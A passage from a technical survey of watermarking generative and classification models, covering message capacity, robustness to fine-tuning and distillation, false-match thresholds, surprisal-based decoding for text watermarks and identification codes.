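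The short message preserved nearly as much information as the long one. By Fano's inequality, recovering 77% of 5-bit messages preserves at least 3.1 bits of information per message. The short message was recovered in full more often because its codewords are farther apart.

Complete recovery is too strict a test for the licensing example. Suppose the owner gives each of the 1,000 firms a random 32-bit string. After light fine-tuning, a reading matches about 30 bits of the right firm's string. The best of the 999 other strings typically matches about 25 bits by chance, so the closest string almost always belongs to the right firm, even though only 12% of readings have no errors. After stronger fine-tuning, the right string matches only about 23 bits, and the closest string usually belongs to another firm.

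Recovery also depends on how the message was embedded. After stronger fine-tuning of all the weights, the detector recovered only 6% of the 5-bit messages when Wang had embedded them with LoRA, compared with 77% when Wang had used full training. Bit accuracy for the 32-bit messages embedded with LoRA fell to 51.9%, close to chance. In another test of LoRA-marked copies, the fine-tuning could change only the parts of the model that the owner had used for embedding, and the detector recovered 96% of the 5-bit messages. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which weights the attacker could change.

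Wang also shows that someone without the key can remove the mark from a model with almost no loss of quality. The scheme's capacity against a determined opponent is therefore close to zero, and Wang proposes it only for audits where nobody is trying to defeat it.

Other marks have different weaknesses. Wang compared the velocity signal with a mark in the weights and a mark in the responses to triggers, each carrying 32 bits. The weight mark survived the stronger fine-tuning completely, while the trigger mark fell to 56% bit accuracy. But the weight mark fell to 55% after changes to the weights that left the model's function exactly the same and had no effect on the velocity detector. Since these changes don't reduce performance either, the weight mark does no better than the others in the contest.

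### Models trained on another model's output

A thief may also *distill* the marked model by training a new model, the *student*, to imitate it. The student can contain no more of the message than its training data contain, so the type of data matters most.

Wang trained some students on the marked model's velocities and others on 2,000 finished pictures. All students in the table below started from the public, unmarked version of the model and trained for 1,000 steps. The constant signal is the same push without the sine.

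| Mark in the source model | Student trained on | 32-bit messages recovered | Bit accuracy | Bits of information left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine, full training | Velocities | 100% | 100% | 32 |
| Sine, full training | Pictures | 0% | 75.8% | 6 |
| Sine, LoRA | Pictures | 4% | 92.1% | 19 |
| Constant, full training | Pictures | 98.3% | 99.9% | 32 |
| None | Pictures | 0% | 52.1% | 0 |

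Training on velocities copies the mark because the mark is part of what the student learns to reproduce. This copying does not require a shared starting point, since three students that started from random weights also returned the complete message. However, the one that Wang checked for quality had a Fréchet distance 1.4 times that of its source. The weight mark passed only to students with the same starting point. In those that started from random weights, its bit accuracy was 45%, no better than chance.

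Student models trained on pictures lost the complete message when the owner had used the sine signal with full training. Because the sine signal causes little distortion, it leaves much less trace in the finished pictures than the constant signal does, so the students have less of it to learn from.

The LoRA result fits this explanation, since LoRA also changed the pictures much more than full training did. Students of the LoRA-marked models kept all the 5-bit messages and 92% of the bits in the 32-bit ones. That is about 29 bits out of 32, usually enough to pick the right firm from a list of 1,000. An owner worried about this kind of copying may have to accept a more visible mark.

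### A copy that sees only labels

A service that returns only class labels gives a student much less to learn from. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that such labels cannot carry a mark. Their example is a ten-class classifier whose mark shifts its predictions slightly towards a chosen class when a picture resembles the trigger. The student never sees the trigger, so it has to learn the mark from these shifts.

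By one estimate, each reply must convey about 5 bits about the resemblance and 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) for the label. A reply that lists all ten probabilities to two decimal places can carry about 11.7 bits, which is enough for both. A reply that gives only the label, called a *hard label*, can carry at most 3.3 bits, and the correct answer already uses all of them.

The conclusion is right for replies that are always correct, and a simpler argument supports it. If the service always returns the label an unmarked model would give, the mark doesn't change the replies, so they contain no information about it. Hard labels can carry a mark only if some of them differ from the unmarked model's.

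However, very few wrong labels would be enough. If a share f of the labels may be wrong, each reply can carry up to H(f) + f log₂ 9 bits about the mark. For f = 1%, this is 0.11 bits per reply, or about 5,600 bits over 50,000 queries. It is harder to make the student learn a general response to the trigger from those labels, and channel capacity does not measure that difficulty.

Xu and colleagues also overstate how badly the mark must fail when they conclude that the error rate for hard labels approaches 1. With their own figures of 5 bits for the source and 3.3 bits for the channel, their formula gives an error rate of about 6%, or about 15% if the channel must also carry the label.

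In the experiments, copies trained on hard labels instead of probabilities kept part of the watermark. The *trigger success rate* is the share of triggers that a copy assigns to the prearranged class and unmarked models do not. For MEA-Defender, an earlier scheme, this rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% with probabilities to 40.8% with hard labels. For DAWN, which deliberately returns some wrong labels, it stayed at 49%.

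On a set of bird pictures, MEA-Defender's success rate even rose, from 69.4% to 97.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to mislabelled queries, noting that the copy's accuracy fell from 74% to 51%. This fall is consistent with their explanation, but it is weak evidence because copies of models with other watermarks lost about as much accuracy.

Neural Honeytrace changes the replies without retraining the model. The closer a query is to the trigger, the more often the service returns the chosen class, so the mark shows only in the proportions of labels over many queries. The changed replies also make copies less accurate. On CIFAR-100, copies trained on hard labels reached 45% accuracy, compared with 57% for copies of a model marked with MEA-Defender.

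Xu and colleagues report that a worst-case ownership claim takes 1,857 queries with Neural Honeytrace, down from 193,252 with MEA-Defender. They did not measure these numbers but calculated them from the lowest trigger success rates, 20.4% and 2.0%, using

N = 77.3 / d²

The constant comes from a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a miss rate of 1%. Because N is inversely proportional to the square of d, a success rate about ten times as high reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 100.

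The improvement is real, but both counts are probably far too high. In this formula, d should be the difference between marked and unmarked models divided by the standard deviation of a single result. Xu and colleagues use the success rate itself, even though the standard deviation is small when the prearranged answer is rare. If unmarked models gave that answer 1% of the time and the copy gave it 3% of the time, counting the answers would distinguish the copy from an unmarked model at the same error rates with fewer than 2,000 queries.

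Even then, the owner could not tell which of the 1,000 firms was responsible, because Neural Honeytrace is a zero-bit mark.

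## Where to set the threshold for declaring a match

A decoder that always picks the best-scoring codeword names a firm even when the model has no watermark, so it needs a threshold for reporting "no match". A stricter threshold makes the decoder miss more altered copies, but a looser one makes it name more innocent firms.

Wang starts with a test in which the owner names one L-bit message in advance and declares a match only if the detector reads exactly that message from the suspect model. An unmarked model passes this test with probability 2^−L.

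### Why the rate is 2^−L

When an owner tests an unmarked model with a fixed set of queries and a hypercube key of L secret directions, reversing a direction changes the sign of the score along it, which flips one bit of the reading. Reversing different subsets of the directions gives 2^L versions of the key, each of which produces a different string, so exactly one produces the claimed string. A random draw makes all the versions equally likely, so the owner drew the matching one with probability 2^−L. For an orthogonal code, swapping the codewords of two messages swaps their readings, so every message is equally likely to come out.

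This argument holds however the model behaves, even if its scores are strongly correlated or far from zero, because all the randomness comes from the key. But the owner must have drawn the key independently of the model's responses, and the probability is over that draw, not over repeated readings. About one key in 32 matches a given clean model on a five-bit claim. If the model's average response outweighs the query noise, such a key will match on nearly every reading, so a second reading will not reveal the false match.

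Wang tested the prediction on an unmarked generator of handwritten digits, using 10,000 fresh keys and 4,096 fresh queries for each. The theory predicts a match rate of 3.125% for five-bit claims. The orthogonal code matched 3.10% of the time and the hypercube code 3.16%. Both rates are well within the variation of about 0.17 percentage points that chance alone would typically produce.

Wang also gives rates between 3.09% and 3.14% for seven other generators, but these are much weaker evidence because they are averages of saved readings over the possible messages. Every reading matches exactly one of the 32 messages, so the average has to be close to 1/32 (3.125%) even if a model always returns the same string.

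No clean model matched a 32-bit claim in a test with 10,000 keys. This shows only that the false-match rate is below 0.03%, at 95% confidence, whereas the theoretical rate is about 2 in 10 billion. Confirming the theoretical rate directly would take about 13 billion keys without a match, so the support for it comes from the symmetry argument. The experiment mainly checks that the software draws and uses its keys in the way needed for that argument to hold.

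### Allowing a few wrong bits

Requiring every bit to match is strict for an altered copy. After light fine-tuning, only 12% of Wang's 32-bit readings had no errors. An owner can instead accept a reading that differs from the claimed bits in at most t positions.

The key's symmetry also gives the false-positive rate of this rule, because it makes all 2^L strings equally likely for an unmarked model. The rate is the number of strings that differ from the claimed string in at most t bits, divided by 2^L. For L = 32 and t = 2, one string has no differences, 32 have one and 496 have two, which makes 529 out of 4.3 billion, or about 1.2 in 10 million.

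An owner who checks many claims has to add up the chances of a false match on each one. The table gives these totals for the 1,000 licensed firms and for a registry of a million owners. The last column assumes independent errors at the 5.1% rate measured after light fine-tuning.

| Wrong bits allowed | False-positive rate for one claim | Expected false matches, 1,000 firms | Expected false matches, a million owners | Fine-tuned copies accepted |
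| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3 in 10 billion | 0.0000002 | 0.0002 | 19% |
| 1 | 7.7 in a billion | 0.000008 | 0.008 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.2 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.3 in a million | 0.001 | 1.3 | 92% |
| 4 | 9.7 in a million | 0.01 | 9.7 | 98% |

The measured recovery of 12% is below the 19% in the first row, so the true acceptance rates may differ somewhat from those in the other rows too. For the 1,000 firms, allowing two or even three errors looks like a good choice. For a million owners, allowing three errors would produce more than one false match, on average, per unmarked model tested. Ten more message bits would roughly offset the thousandfold increase in the number of owners. With 42 bits and two errors allowed, a million owners would produce an average of 0.0002 false matches per unmarked model.

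The number of models tested also matters. Suppose an owner checks 10,000 services for a five-bit watermark, and ten of them are real copies. The test flags all ten, along with about 312 services that are not copies, so 97% of the matches are wrong even though the false-positive rate is 3%. With 32 bits and two errors allowed, the same search would produce about 0.001 false matches on average.

### Strong evidence from a failed reading

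A reading can be excellent evidence for a named claim even if it doesn't recover the whole message. Wang's 128-bit copies had about four wrong bits per reading, and the detector recovered the whole message only 1% of the time. But the probability that an unmarked model would match a given claim on at least 124 of 128 bits is only about 3 in 10^32. Even if 18 bits were wrong, the probability of an unmarked model matching at least that closely would be about 1 in 10^17. Failures that the formula leaves out, such as a leaked key or a mislabelled file, are far more likely than either coincidence.

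Short messages have much less room for errors. After stronger fine-tuning, about 23 of 32 bits matched the right string. An unmarked model matches at least that many 1% of the time, so this result is weak evidence against a single firm that the owner already suspected.

### What can make these figures wrong

The formula fails badly if the unmarked model's responses are related to the claimed message. With fair, independent bits, an unmarked classifier would match at least 49 of 50 bits about 5 times in 10^14. One of the six unmarked classifiers in the BlackMarks test matched that many, because the owner had chosen the trigger pictures to fit the message. Drawing the message at random, independently of the triggers, fixes this, because any fixed string of replies then matches it with probability 2^−L, even if the replies are correlated with each other.

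Correlated bits raise the false-positive rate when the message has a matching pattern. Suppose an owner writes each of eight bits four times, using four nearly identical triggers for each bit. An unmarked model will tend to give the same reply to all four triggers. If it always does, the 32 written bits provide only as much evidence as eight, and the false-positive rate is 1 in 256. Bias can also raise the rate. If each bit independently agrees with the claim 60% of the time, all 32 agree about 8 times in 100 million, over 300 times the rate for fair bits.

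If an owner reuses a key, the expected number of false matches is still correct on average over keys, but the results are no longer independent. If 20 services run lightly modified versions of one public model, a key that falsely matches one of them will probably match most of the others, so the owner shouldn't count those matches as separate evidence. Requiring matches on two five-bit marks with independent keys reduces the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,024, but two readings with one key may leave it near 1 in 32.

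These figures are valid only if the claimant chose the key before seeing the model. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could record the model's responses once and test new keys against the recording without further queries. With 32 bits and two errors allowed, about one key in 8 million would match. An even easier method would be to decode a string from the model with any key and claim that string as the watermark.

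The owner has to fix both the key and the message before the suspect model appears, and be able to prove it without publishing them. Cryptographers call this a *commitment*. *Commitment over Gaussian channels with deterministic identification codes* (Colomer, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements: the receiver learns nothing about the value before it is revealed, the sender cannot change it, and the receiver can check it afterwards. A dated commitment to the key and the list of licensees would be enough here. Once the owner reveals the key in a dispute, others can use it to plant or remove marks, so matches on models released later are weak evidence.

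### Score thresholds and the query budget

Agreement between bits ignores how strongly the model responded. The detector can instead compute the correlation between its averaged reading and the claimed codeword, and declare a match if this score exceeds a threshold. In Wang's setting, the score of an unmarked model is

⟨b, c⟩ + noise, with a standard deviation of σ/√N

where ⟨b, c⟩ is the model's average background response along the codeword. A mark of full strength adds ε/2, which was about 1.05σ in the models with 128 secret directions.

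The noise shrinks as the query budget N grows, so the threshold must change with N. Suppose the background is zero and the owner wants a threshold of five standard deviations of the noise, for a false-positive rate of 0.3 in a million. With 4,096 queries, the threshold is 0.078σ. If the owner kept that threshold but made only 32 queries, it would be less than half a standard deviation, and 33% of unmarked models would exceed it.

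The opposite mistake is to keep a threshold set for few queries while making many more, which causes the owner to miss altered copies. The correct threshold for 32 queries is 0.88σ. A copy that had kept 80% of its signal would score 0.84σ on average, so the owner would miss it at this threshold no matter how many more queries they made. With 4,096 queries and the correct threshold for that number, the detector would find about 96% of copies that had kept a tenth of the signal.

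More queries do not reduce the background term. If ⟨b, c⟩ is 0.1σ, it is about half a standard deviation of the noise at 32 queries and does little harm. At 4,096 queries it is 6.4 standard deviations, and a five-deviation threshold would flag the unmarked model 92% of the time. A safe threshold therefore has the form

B + zσ/√N

where B is an upper limit on the background and z sets the tolerated rate of chance errors. The owner can measure the background of their own clean model and subtract it, but an unrelated firm's model has a different one.

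Repeating Wang's clean-model test on the suspect itself would solve this problem. The detector stores the suspect's responses and computes the score under many keys that nobody has used for a mark. If the model is unmarked, the owner's key is another random draw and has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring highest among a million keys. This comparison accounts for the query budget and the suspect's background. It also takes little compute, because the detector can average the responses once and reuse the result for every key.

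Searching for a match among many codewords requires a higher threshold than checking one. Suppose that the background is known, and the owner wants to detect 99% of marked copies with at most a 0.1% chance of any false match. Checking one named firm then requires N s of about 29, where N is the number of queries and s is the signal-to-noise ratio of one query. Searching 1,000 firms requires about 50, and searching a million requires about 69. At the signal strength Wang measured, these values correspond to 27, 46 and 63 queries, so correcting for many firms adds few queries when the signal is strong.

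In a marked copy, several codewords can score above the threshold. Among 1,024 random codewords in 32 dimensions, the closest two are about 0.75 apart. At N s = 50, a copy marked with one of them would give the other an average score of 5.1 standard deviations, above the threshold of 4.75 for 1,000 firms. The detector should therefore name the firm with the highest score, provided that score exceeds the threshold.

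### A surprisal threshold for text

A sufficiently predictable text can match an innocent user's key by chance. This is a risk in the scheme from *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* described earlier, whose decoder looks for a key that reproduces the whole text. If a source emits a common symbol 90% of the time, the probability of ten common symbols in a row is 35%, so about 350 of 1,000 firms' keys would produce them.

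Li and colleagues therefore make the decoder name one of N users only if the surprisal of the whole text, log₂(1/p(x)), is greater than

log₂(N/d)

where d is the accepted chance of accusing any innocent user. The proof is short. An innocent user's key corresponds to a single text. If that text has a probability of d/N or more, the decoder declines to answer when it sees it. If the probability is lower, the real text coincides with it less than a share d/N of the time. Adding up the innocent users gives a total below d. This holds for texts of any length and for any source, as long as the decoder knows the model's probabilities and receives the text unedited.

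The random keys protect against false matches on text that did not come from the model, such as text written by a person. A randomly drawn key reproduces a text x with probability p(x), which is again below d/N whenever the decoder returns an answer.

With N = 2^20 users and d at one in a million, the threshold is 20 + 19.9, or about 40 bits. Text with an average of 2 bits per token reaches it after about 20 tokens. About half of the 40 bits are needed to identify the user, and the rest to limit false accusations. Doubling the number of users adds half a token to the length required, and making d a thousand times smaller adds five tokens. For the 1,000 licensed firms, the threshold is about 30 bits, or 15 tokens.

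These lengths are averages, so many texts of 20 tokens will fall short of 40 bits. If the surprisal varied independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 bits, it would take about 32 tokens for 98% of texts to reach 40 bits.

A decoder without the threshold would accept any key that reproduces the text. To guard against false matches, it could wait until their expected number falls below one, but this takes longer than necessary because rare, highly predictable texts raise the average. The surprisal rule does not declare a match for those texts. The expected number depends on the *collision entropy*, −log₂ Σ p(x)², which gives extra weight to predictable texts. For the source with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the collision entropy is 0.286 bits per symbol and the ordinary entropy is 0.469, so naming one of 2^32 users would seem to take 112 symbols instead of 68.

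Li and colleagues simulated both decoders on this source with d at 5%. The decoder with the threshold accused a particular innocent user at a rate of at most 0.11 times the limit of d/N, while the decoder without it exceeded the limit by a factor of between 10 and 10,000. They also measured the two entropies on three small language models and found ratios of 1.61 for GPT-2, 1.60 for Pythia-410M and 1.57 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Waiting for innocent matches to disappear would therefore take about 60% more text than using the surprisal threshold. They calculated the required lengths for the language models from the entropies and did not test the guarantee on those models.

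### Texts that reveal a mark but not its user

Some texts are long enough to show that a mark is present but too short to show whose it is. The owner should then report a marked text from an unknown user. If a mark may change each token's distribution by at most Δ bits, the information profile described earlier adds up to at most nΔ bits over n tokens. By Fano's inequality, any method of naming one of N users fails with probability at least

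1 − (nΔ + 1)/log₂ N

With 2^20 users and a text that carries 10 bits, at least 45% of attempts to identify the user fail. The text length needed to detect the watermark does not depend on the number of users, N, provided that some test can recognise the watermark without trying every user's key. Identification needs longer texts as N grows, so the range of lengths that allow detection but not identification widens.

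In a simulation with 4,096 users and a weak mark, Li and colleagues detected 99% of marked texts at 1,400 symbols but named the right user in only 28% of cases. At 2,200 symbols, they named the right user 55% of the time.

A stronger mark makes the range much shorter. On GPT-2, a mark that favours a keyed quarter of the vocabulary raised the share of favoured tokens from 25% to 62%, and detection became nearly certain at about 28 tokens. The length needed to name the right user half of the time rose from 16 tokens for 2^8 users to 61 for 2^28, or about 2.3 tokens for each doubling. By these figures, the licensing example hardly has such a range, because with 1,000 firms, naming would reach 50% accuracy at about 21 tokens, before detection is nearly certain. However, an owner would want to be right far more than half of the time, which would take more tokens.

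### The best possible design under a worst-case false-alarm limit

The surprisal threshold turns out to be close to a fundamental limit. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, consider a decoder that returns either one of T messages or "no mark". It must return a message for unmarked text with probability at most α, whatever that text's distribution. The scheme must also be distortion-free. The lowest miss rate that a scheme can guarantee for every message is then

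1 − Σ min(α/T, P(x))

where P(x) is the model's probability of the complete text x, and the sum is over all possible texts.

The limit comes from dividing the keys among the messages. Any text x could be unmarked, so for each x, at most a fraction α of the keys may decode to a message. The T messages split this fraction, so each gets at most α/T on average. The total probability that the decoder recovers a given message from x is therefore at most about α/T, and never more than P(x), the probability that x occurs. With a single message, this is the zero-bit limit of He and colleagues.

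If no text has a probability above α/T, the sum is 1 and the miss rate can be zero. Every text then has a surprisal of at least log₂(T/α), the same expression that Li and colleagues use as their threshold. For texts below that threshold, their rule always returns no answer, while an optimal scheme can still recover the message from some occurrences. If a text has probability 4α/T, for example, the optimal scheme succeeds on a quarter of its occurrences.

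In the earlier "Paris" example, a zero-bit scheme with α at 1% missed at least 89% of marked answers. With 1,000 messages, each message's share of α is 0.001%. If the other possible answers are ten words with a probability of 1% each, every scheme misses at least 99.98% of marked answers.

Huang and colleagues give two constructions that reach the limit. In both, each key is a table that assigns the T messages to T different texts and labels the remaining texts "no mark". To embed a message, the sampler tries to pair a key with the text that the key assigns to that message. This is difficult because each text and each key must also appear equally often whichever message is embedded. Otherwise, the text or the key alone would reveal information about the message.

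For example, suppose three texts have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, there are two messages, and α is 0.9 (far too high for practice, but it makes the arithmetic easy). No text may contribute more than 0.45. The third text exceeds this limit by 0.15, which is the lowest possible miss rate. One construction treats the excess as a fictitious fourth text, builds balanced tables for all four, and replaces the fourth with the third. The other construction divides the probabilities into parts and needs fewer keys.

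An earlier construction by He and colleagues allowed too few tables. Huang and colleagues show that it cannot reach the optimal miss rate for texts with probabilities of 1%, 4% and 95%, so the problem had remained open.

The optimal schemes are not yet practical. With 1,000 messages and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even the construction that needs fewer keys requires so many for a single token that the number of keys is nearly 4,700 digits long. Treating whole texts as single symbols makes the tables far larger, while applying the scheme token by token is not proven optimal for the whole text. The analysis also does not cover edits to the text.

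### When the detector only checks a named claim

The limits on message length so far apply to a detector that has to find out what the message is. A detector that only checks whether a model carries one named claim has an easier task. In 1989, Ahlswede and Dueck proved that the number of claims it can tell apart grows as

2^(2^(nR))

for n uses of a noisy channel, whereas the number of messages it can read grows only as 2^(nR). The rate R can be anything below Shannon's capacity in both cases. This task is called *identification via channels*.

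*Deterministic identification over channels with finite output* (2024) describes a method that starts from an ordinary code with M codewords. Each claim corresponds to a large subset of these codewords, and the encoder sends one member of the subset at random. The detector reads the codeword and checks whether it belongs to the subset for the named claim. A false match occurs if the codeword was sent for a different claim but also belongs to the named claim's subset. The proof relies on the fact, given in *Zero-entropy encoders and simultaneous decoders in identification via quantum channels* (2024), that a set of M elements has exponentially many subsets, any two of which overlap only slightly.

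Polynomials give a concrete example. Wang's generators reliably carried 20 bits, enough for two numbers between 0 and 1,023. Suppose a claim is a list of eleven such numbers, or 110 bits. Use them as the coefficients of a polynomial f over a finite field of 1,024 elements. The owner picks a random number r from the field and embeds the pair (r, f(r)). To check a claim, the detector reads the pair and tests whether the claimed polynomial takes the value f(r) at r. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than ten points, so a wrong claim passes with probability at most 10/1,024, or about 1%.

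A detector can therefore use a 20-bit mark to check any of 2^110 claims, although it could read only 2^20 different messages from the mark. With 32 embedded bits, the same method can check claims 10,496 bits long at the same error rate. The claim could then be the text of a short licence instead of a number in a registry.

This capacity makes false matches more likely. Each claim accepts 1,024 different pairs, so an unmarked model passes a given check with probability 1 in 1,024 instead of 1 in a million. The claims also overlap. If 1,000 firms had random claims and the owner checked all of them against one firm's copy, about one innocent firm's claim would match in addition to the right one. An ordinary ten-bit number is better for the licensing example, because the owner has few claims and needs to know which one is right.

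In a model watermark, the owner makes the encoder's random choice, r, once and trains it into the copy, so every later query reads the same pair. If a wrong claim happens to agree at that r, it will pass every time. Anyone who learns the pair can also easily write a false claim that fits it, so the parties must commit to their claims before the owner reveals the reading.

Without a random choice, the doubly exponential growth disappears. *Commitment over Gaussian channels with deterministic identification codes* reports that the length of a claim in bits then grows only in proportion to n on a channel with finitely many symbols, as for ordinary messages, though possibly at a higher rate, and as (n/2) log₂ n on the Gaussian channel. The Gaussian result holds roughly because the codewords lie in a ball whose radius grows as √n, while two of them can be told apart at a few standard deviations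 of noise, so about (√n)^n codewords fit. Colomer, Deppe and colleagues (2025) show in *Rate-reliability functions for deterministic identification* that, for channels with finitely many outputs, even this advantage over ordinary messages shrinks to a constant factor if the error rates must fall exponentially with n.

Steinberg and Merhav (2000), in *Identification in the presence of side information with application to watermarking*, apply identification to marks in content such as pictures and text. They give a formula for the identification capacity when both the embedder and the detector have the original, but only upper and lower bounds when only the embedder has it. For a model watermark, the original is the clean model, which an owner checking a suspect service has but an outside auditor often does not.
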